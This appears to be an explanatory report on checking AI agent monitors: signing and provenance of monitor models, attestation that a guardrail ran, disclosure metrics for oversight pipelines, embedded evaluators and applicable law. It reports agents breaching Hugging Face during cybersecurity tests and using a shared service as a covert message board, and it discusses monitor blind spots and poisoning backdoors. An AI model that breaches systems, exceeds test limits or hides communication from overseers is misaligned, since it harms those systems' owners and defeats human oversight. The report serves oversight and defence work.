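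Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that people can add to but not edit. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises vendors to watch this log for signatures in their name that they did not make. If someone stole a vendor's login and signed an altered monitor, every customer's verification would pass, but the log would contain a false entry that the vendor could recognize if it checked.

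### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, which would include any safety classifiers. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature does not cover what happened to the model between training and signing. The 131-gigabyte example is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A customer who verifies the signature learns that NVIDIA published these files, but has to trust NVIDIA that they came from Meta.

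IBM signs its Granite language models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* calls signing an experimental feature that may change in ways that break existing setups, and the method has already changed. Customers verify models up to version 4.2 against an IBM login, and models from version 5.0 onward against a certificate. IBM also offers Granite Guardian, a family of models that detect risks in other models' prompts and responses, much like the insurance firm's monitor. IBM does not state in that document whether it signs the Guardian models.

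OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach that Google prototyped on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. The site signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This is convenient, but the signature then depends on the security of that account.

The tools are still young. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, yet the package listing for version 1.1.1, released that October, classed it as alpha software. Sigstore also had a serious flaw that let an attacker keep forging signatures after the signer's access should have expired. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports that the company disclosed the flaw on November 22, 2026. The maintainers fixed it the same day.

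### What build provenance adds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for provenance records. An SLSA build record names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated process that built the file (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

For a monitor, the equivalent would be a signed statement that the vendor's build system produced the files with these hashes by running this version of the training code on this base model and these datasets. OMS does not yet include all of that, though in 2025 its developers planned to add training data sources, the hardware used and other details. A separate project generates SLSA records for models trained through GitHub or Google's cloud.

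An attack on Ultralytics, which makes image recognition software, shows how provenance helps and where it falls short. In December 2024, attackers got the company's own release process to publish malicious versions with valid attestations. They later used a stolen token to upload more malicious versions, which had no attestations. Customers who trusted any release with a valid attestation would have installed the first batch. But investigators could use the missing attestations to tell which releases had been uploaded with the token.

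A provenance record can also be incomplete without showing it. Under SLSA, software that reads these records should treat an empty field and a missing field as the same thing. If a monitor's record lists only the vendor's own datasets, there may have been no others, or others may have been used but not recorded.

A firm that buys a monitor mostly has to trust whoever signed the record of how it was built. The firm can't easily check that record by repeating the build, as it sometimes could with ordinary software.

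### An inventory of models and datasets

An inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and software in a system. It is useful when one of them turns out to have a problem. Maruseac (2025) gives the example of finding every model and agent trained on a poisoned dataset, before any of them is deployed.

Suppose a dataset of past agent sessions turns out to contain false labels, and the insurance firm has 12 models in use. If the firm keeps an inventory, it can search for the dataset's hash and find that two models used it directly and that its monitor was fine-tuned from one of them. Otherwise, someone has to ask 12 teams, some of whose members may have left. The search finds the monitor only if the inventory also records which model each model was fine-tuned from. SLSA has drafted a way to link the inventory to a separate signed record for each component.

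An automated check can read the inventory before a model starts. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a computer cluster that blocked a correctly signed model because of its license. A firm could use the same kind of rule to block a monitor that has no evaluation results or uses a dataset on the firm's list of withdrawn data.

Bisi (2026) argues in *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* that inventories fail when companies abandon them after signing. An inventory can be correct at release and useless a month later, because a dataset that looked fine may turn out to be poisoned. Somebody has to search the old inventories again whenever a warning about a dataset appears.

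### Proof that a check ran

Signatures, provenance and inventories describe files, so a company can hold a correctly signed monitor and never run it. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the machine sign a statement about which program it ran.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for people who use an agent that somebody else operates. The operator claims to check the agent's work with a guardrail, and the user wants proof. The system works as follows:

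1. The operator loads the guardrail into an enclave, a part of the machine that even the operator cannot tamper with.
2. The enclave's platform computes *m*, a hash of the program it has loaded.
3. The guardrail checks the user's request *x* and the agent's response *r*, and the program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The platform signs *m* and *d* together with a key that the operator cannot reach.
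5. The user works out what *m* should be from the guardrail's public source code, recomputes *d* from the conversation, and checks the signature.

If everything matches, this guardrail ran when the agent answered this request. The user never sees the operator's private prompts. In simulated attacks, verification detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the attestation and all 100 changes to the response.

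The system made responses 34% slower on average. Producing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole program in memory. For a machine that runs all the time, the difference is only about $133 a month. The slowdown matters less for an asynchronous monitor.

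The overhead for a monitor could be much higher, because the guardrail model in these experiments ran outside the enclave. The program queried Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, through an outside company's interface. The attestation therefore covered the code that called the model but not the model's weights. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether they trust the outside service. To attest to the weights as well, the operator would have to run the model on hardware that supports attestation, which takes far more memory and computing power.

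Users also have to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to compute *m* correctly and protect the key. The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, not that its verdicts were correct. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct. Jin and colleagues warn operators not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

The insurance firm could also use attestations to help measure coverage. If its agents ran 10,000 sessions and the monitor's enclave signed 9,400 attestations, the firm has no proof that the monitor read the other 600 sessions. But if the log collector had cut off a long command, the attestation would confirm only that the monitor had read the shortened version.

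Jin and colleagues cite related work by Schnabl on "attestable audits", which prove that the model a user is talking to has passed a particular audit. The audit runs inside the enclave, so the operator can't run it on one model and offer customers another.

### A complete record for a monitor

A signature on the weights leaves out much of what determines a monitor's verdicts. A fuller record would have these parts:

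| Part | What the firm would record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The publisher, version and hash of every file | Somebody replaces the model unnoticed |
| Training data | The source and hash of each dataset | The firm can't tell whether a poisoned dataset affects it |
| Fine-tuning | The added data, code and settings, with the model's hashes before and after | Nobody can trace the monitor back to its base model |
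| Prompt | The full text | The verdicts change although the model has not |
| Threshold | The number and the scale it belongs to | A threshold of 70 meets scores from 0 to 10 |
| Software | The versions and hashes of the log collector, the filter and the program that runs the model | A correct model receives incomplete records |
| Evaluation results | The test set's hash, the date, the detection rate and the false alarm rate | The firm has no baseline for measuring drift |

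The firm can do much of this with existing tools. OMS covers any file in the folder, so the firm can add its prompt, threshold and test results as files and sign the folder itself. If someone then raises the threshold from 70 to 80, verification fails until an authorized person signs the new version. The signed folder also lets the firm roll back the prompt and threshold together.

This works only if the monitor reads its threshold from the signed folder. If an environment variable on the server overrides it, verification will pass even though the monitor uses a different threshold.

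Training data will often be the weakest part of the record. IBM says it discloses Granite's training data sources, but many publishers release only the weights. A firm that fine-tunes a model released that way can fully document its own 5,000 examples and still know almost nothing about the trillions of words the model was first trained on. It should write "unknown" in the record, so that a later reader doesn't take a blank to mean that no problems were found.

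### A hosted model behind an unchanged name

If a vendor runs the model, the first row of the record has no hash. Suppose the insurance firm tests a hosted monitor in June, measures a detection rate of 90%, and signs a record containing the model's name, the firm's own prompt and threshold, and the test results. In September the vendor puts a new model behind the same name. The firm's verification still passes because every file it can hash is unchanged, but the 90% was measured on a model the firm no longer uses.

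A name can also pass to a new owner. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported a weakness in npm, the main public store for JavaScript software. npm had tied the right to publish a package to the name of a code repository, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name could have published the package tied to it. Nesbitt notes that npm could have used the repository's permanent ID instead. GitHub, which runs npm, says it has released fixes.

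The firm can ask its vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can also repeat its known-answer tests, although these may miss a small change.

The vendor would do better to sign each verdict together with the hash of the model that produced it. Without hardware attestation, the firm would have only the vendor's word that the hash is the right one, but it would at least see the hash change in September and know to test again.

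A vendor can also let customers run the monitor on their own machines without being able to copy it. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE introduced a format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the vendor's weights become usable only in a serving program that the vendor has approved. The format is meant to protect the vendor's secrets, but it could also help the customer, since nobody can swap in a different model under the same name without changing the customer's own server. The format is unproven. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, noted that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

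### A valid signature on a bad monitor

Every record described so far could be complete and correct even if the monitor doesn't work. Similarly, Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days* that the hashes programmers store to fix a version can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was stored, but not that it was the right file. Nesbitt recommends signatures and provenance, which tie the file to a known source and process. Even the right model file from the right source can be a problem, because the model's behavior comes from training data that nobody has read in full.

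Inspecting each dataset separately may not be enough either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned training data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A provenance record would still help afterwards by showing which datasets were combined to train the monitor.

Accuracy needs separate evidence too. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A vendor can sign a claim about these properties, such as a score on a named test, and the signature then shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. But if the vendor tested the monitor on easy cases, the score is uninformative even when the signature is valid.

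NVIDIA separates these questions in its process for agent skills. It scans a skill for risky behavior, tests whether the skill improves an agent's work, and only then signs it. NVIDIA writes in its documentation that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." A firm could treat its monitor the same way, with one person responsible for the accuracy tests and another for the signature.

### Whether to require these records

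The strongest reason to require records is that firms need them most after something goes wrong, when it is too late to create them. A firm that learns of a poisoned dataset or a stolen signing key wants to know within hours whether its monitor is affected. Records also make vendors accountable. Under CoSAI's approach, each vendor signs specific claims, so customers who catch a false one can stop trusting that vendor. There may also be a legal reason, since OpenSSF (2026) presents attestations as a way to help companies meet the due diligence requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products.

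The most common objection is the effort involved. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adopting it were complex implementation and unclear communication. CoSAI expects problems when a company with detailed records buys models from one that offers only a basic signature, because the buyer's software has to handle the missing information. The US government gave a similar reason for dropping its supplier declarations. However, a signature on a particular file is easier to produce and check than those declarations were. NVIDIA reports that adding signatures to its publishing process went smoothly.

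Vendors also have secrets to protect. Training data may be commercially valuable or contain personal information, and a published prompt and threshold would reveal to an agent what the monitor looks for. Hashes solve part of this problem, because a vendor can publish a dataset's hash now and later show the data to an auditor, who can confirm that it matches. The conflict is harder to resolve in the system that Jin and colleagues built, because users can verify the guardrail only if its code is public. If the monitor were private, someone both sides trust would need to inspect the code and vouch for the expected value of *m*.

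Better tools won't remove the objection that a signature can give false assurance. People can easily take a "signed" badge to mean "safe", and a vendor could meet a signing requirement with a monitor that catches nothing. Requiring evaluation results alongside the signature would reduce this risk, particularly if the customer chooses the test cases.

These objections apply more strongly to full provenance and hardware attestation than to the basic records. Hashing and signing a monitor's files, prompt and threshold takes minutes. Firms could reasonably require these records from every vendor, along with notice whenever a hosted model changes, and keep hardware attestation for cases where they don't trust the operator to run the monitor at all. A vendor could still sign a false statement about which model it was running, but the customer would then have a signed copy of that statement.

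## What outsiders can check about a company's monitoring

Provenance records let a customer confirm which monitor a company runs, but they don't show how much that monitor catches. Most published figures on this come from the companies themselves. In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reviewed what AI companies disclose about monitoring their own agents. As far as GovAI knew, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything, and outsiders could not tell from either company's figures how well its whole oversight pipeline worked.

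### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads the transcript of an agent's work after the agent has acted. Companies have few real cases of sabotage to test such a monitor on, so OpenAI and Anthropic run a form of known-answer test with synthetic attacks. Somebody constructs a transcript in which an agent does the kind of harm a misaligned model might attempt, and the company checks whether the monitor flags it.

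Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts of synthetic attacks, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the reported rate as above 80%. But Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts reach a person, and later filters can discard some of them. If the filters keep every flagged transcript, at least 80 of 100 synthetic attacks reach a reviewer. If they keep half, as few as 40 might, and the published rate would be the same. According to the paper, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively tested the stages where software summarizes flagged cases and people review them. It also sometimes updates its filters without measuring how many true alerts the new version loses.

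OpenAI's main published evidence for its monitor is that it flagged everything employees had reported. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious misbehavior. For example, if 50 of 1,000 bad sessions are obvious and employees report only those, a monitor that catches all 50 but only a fifth of the other 950 would flag everything employees reported while catching just 24% of the bad sessions.

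### What GovAI wants companies to publish

GovAI first asks companies to report how much of their models' output they monitor, with separate figures for different types of deployment. A single overall figure can mislead. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. In October, researchers working with METR looked at OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of these agents' traffic qualified for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of traffic, and separate figures would show whether they do.

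They would also have shown an important gap that Charnock and colleagues note: OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators also estimated that the transcripts of that incident were missing about 10% of the agents' activity because the machines had been reset or had stopped early.

In two more recommendations, GovAI asks companies to report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Together with coverage, these figures would let an outsider estimate most of the rates that, multiplied together, determine how many bad sessions a company catches.

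The share of cases that reviewers escalate can matter as much as the monitor's detection rate. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's security staff noticed agents using a shared software service as a message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The people who led a later security response did not know about the message board, and the evaluations resumed after they had repaired the service. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because people had already seen the evidence. Testing how reviewers handle such evidence takes a reasonable amount of staff time. If each transcript takes ten minutes to review, 300 transcripts take 50 hours.

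GovAI also asks for the time between an attack and its detection. An average alone would be misleading. If 95 of 100 test attacks reach a reviewer within an hour and the other five take three days, the average is about four and a half hours, which describes none of them. Companies should also report the slowest cases, since an agent can do the most damage in those, and say whether they measured the delay in live use. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it worked this out after the breach, when its engineers already knew what had happened.

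GovAI's last recommendation is to make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a company might face. If the synthetic attacks are too easy to catch, an outsider learns little from the share sent to review or the share escalated.

### What 300 synthetic transcripts can show

A perfect test result still leaves room for misses, and statisticians have a shortcut for estimating how much. Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of all attacks. The chance that it catches 300 in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution to:

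(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If a monitor misses nothing in 300 tests, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a miss, as long as *n* is reasonably large. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. The rule applies only to a perfect score. With one miss in 300 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

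The rule also assumes the tests are independent, which synthetic transcripts often won't be. A company might ask a language model to write 30 versions of each of ten attacks. If the monitor either catches all 30 versions of an attack or misses them all, the company has in effect run only ten tests. A perfect score on ten tests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Even 300 independent tests support a conclusion only about attacks like the ones tested. Suppose 70% of real attacks resemble the test set, and the monitor misses 1% of those but half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 15.7%, but further tests from the same set would still show a rate of about 1%, however many were run.

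A company can partly check how closely its synthetic transcripts resemble real ones. It could pair 100 synthetic transcripts with 100 real ones from similar tasks and ask a person or model to pick the synthetic one in each pair. Someone guessing would get about 50 right, and would get 60 or more only about 3% of the time. If people or models do much better than chance, the monitor might be able to recognize a test too. But this checks only whether the transcripts look real. Nobody can compare them with a future model's attacks, so an outside evaluator should write some of the cases, and the company's engineers should not see them beforehand.

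### Test images at the airport

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener should stop the bag, and the software then shows that the threat was a test. Supervisors can measure each screener's detection rate without bringing a weapon into the building.

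The inserted images may also help screeners stay alert, because people who almost never find anything seem to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reviewers of AI alerts could easily develop the same habit. In the earlier example, the monitor produced 1,009 alerts from a million sessions, of which nine were correct. Adding 100 synthetic attacks would raise the share of alerts worth escalating from just under 1% to about 10%. The company would have to spread these tests through the year, because reviewers who expect a test week will score better that week. It would also have to reveal each test promptly, as the airport software does, so that nobody shuts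 down an agent over an invented attack.

A projected image tests only the person at the screen. It can't reveal that a bag went around the machine or that a guard waved a passenger through. Undercover staff test the whole checkpoint by trying to carry mock weapons and explosives through it. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got such items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. These investigators knew the procedures and were trying to beat them, so their results aren't directly comparable with projected-image scores. Still, an airport with excellent projected-image scores could do badly in the undercover test.

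Synthetic transcripts have the same limit if the company gives them straight to the monitor, because that skips the logging. In a fuller test, an agent would carry out a harmless imitation of an attack in a copy of the company's systems, and testers would trace the record of it through the log collector, monitor, filter and reviewer. The company should not tell the reviewers about the test beforehand.

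### Who sets the terms of access

Outsiders need access to the company's internal systems to run such a test or check the company's own. Charnock and colleagues describe "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the company's offices. They argue that evaluators often cannot examine internal monitoring properly from outside, because it depends on permissions, tools and habits that constantly change.

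The first assessments support that argument. Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks in 2026 testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several gaps. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its live safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes.

Such findings depend on what the company lets evaluators see and publish. The terms have varied a good deal:

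| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | What the company may remove from the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident, mostly one week of it | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access similar to an employee's | Under limits its chief executive proposed, sensitive or confidential material, but not a finding because it is unfavorable |
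| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavorable |

The scope of an outside test can determine what it finds. OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes that work as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods. But those teams assessed what the models could do, not whether OpenAI would notice if the models misbehaved.

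The Hugging Face investigation was narrower than some people wanted. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in all and focused mostly on July 7 to 13, according to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Singh reports that the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators could not query the model involved. A September letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data from only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

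Some redaction is reasonable, because a full description of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But readers can't easily tell how much a redaction has changed a report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This helps, but readers have to take METR's word for it. Four companies agreed to stronger terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which they had no right to approve the report.

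Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another safeguard. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If an engineer told them that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could still say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

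Anthropic's arrangement with METR, as described, looks more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators are involved and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a more familiar conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, AI companies would pay into a common fund, and the fund's managers would choose the evaluators. If the companies did not control the fund, none of them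 could get a more lenient evaluator by threatening to stop paying.

Different funding would not make evaluators fully independent, because they also depend on the company for access. Singh notes that METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face work that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced some of its drafting and redaction judgments, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. A right of access that the company cannot withdraw would help more than different funding.

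### Who could do the checking

A company could start with an internal team that does not build the monitor. This team can run synthetic attacks every day, read unredacted records and start work within minutes of an incident. It needs no special legal agreement, and trade secrets stay inside the company. But its members and the monitor's builders work for the same executives, who may not want to delay a product because of a bad result. Having the team report to the board reduces that conflict, but outsiders can't easily see whether the arrangement works. Senator Blumenthal had to write to OpenAI to ask when its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, learned of the agents' breaches.

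A contracted evaluator brings skills the company may lack and has less reason to protect the people who built the monitor. METR, Apollo Research and Accenture all fill this role, with different specialties and sources of income. Evaluators can also get problems fixed quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one problem METR found in its monitoring. But METR's public account describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem.

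The market for this work is small, so commercial ties are hard to avoid. In November OpenAI also chose Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to help monitor its training runs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing such conflicts and having evaluators wait before taking jobs at companies they have assessed. They advise against excluding everyone with past ties, because too few qualified people would be left.

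An accredited auditor could lose their professional license. In accounting, US audit firms must also disclose relationships that could affect their independence, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. Shared standards let readers compare one company's audit with another's. AI monitoring has no such standards yet, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure but would have no agreed basis for deciding whether a detection rate of 80% was good enough. Accreditation also doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. For a monitor, that would mean keeping its verdicts, settings and discarded alerts from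 the start.

A government institute could have the legal power to enter a company without an invitation. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest US banks. The institute could also read classified intelligence about threats. It would need many more specialists than governments usually employ, and its priorities might change after an election. A government also has a conflict of interest if it buys models for its own agencies from the company it inspects. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not yet have a firm basis in law. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

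Outside evaluators that run dangerous tests on a company's models also need monitors of their own. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by others. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In another, the contractor Irregular had intended to isolate its tests from the internet.

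An internal team is best placed to run frequent tests, while an outside evaluator can write some of the test cases, check the resulting figures and publish them. Until a government institute has the right to demand entry, the outside evaluator needs a contract that gives the company no veto and a way to take its findings to the board if the company ignores them.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for caution. Evaluators may learn trade secrets, and a court may order a company to hand over their reports. A US court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Only companies that volunteer for outside checks take on these risks, which is a good argument for making the checks compulsory.

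### What the law requires in December 2026

The law now requires some AI developers to assess their risks, but it covers monitors in much less detail. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and test those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models.

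California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of whether a large developer has complied with its framework requirements.

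| Rule | Who checks | Does it reach the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Indirectly, if the provider relies on the monitor to reduce a risk |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators, for companies that sign | The outside evaluations concern the model |
| California SB 53 | The state receives reports; no compulsory audit | Partly, because the framework must address models that get around oversight |
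| New York RAISE Act | The state, from January 2027 | Indirectly, through the safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Indirectly, if the company's framework relies on the monitor |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent auditors | Its published summary lists duties for developers and does not mention monitors |

The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), drawing it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification. The FRONTIER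 Act has not become law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate for monitors or requires a company to publish its monitor's rate. They apply only to developers of the most advanced models, so the insurance firm, which only uses an agent, has no duty under them to test its monitor. For developers, the simplest improvement would be to add GovAI's figures to the summaries California already collects. The state would then learn what share of synthetic attacks reached a person and how long that took, and could ask an outside evaluator to repeat the test.
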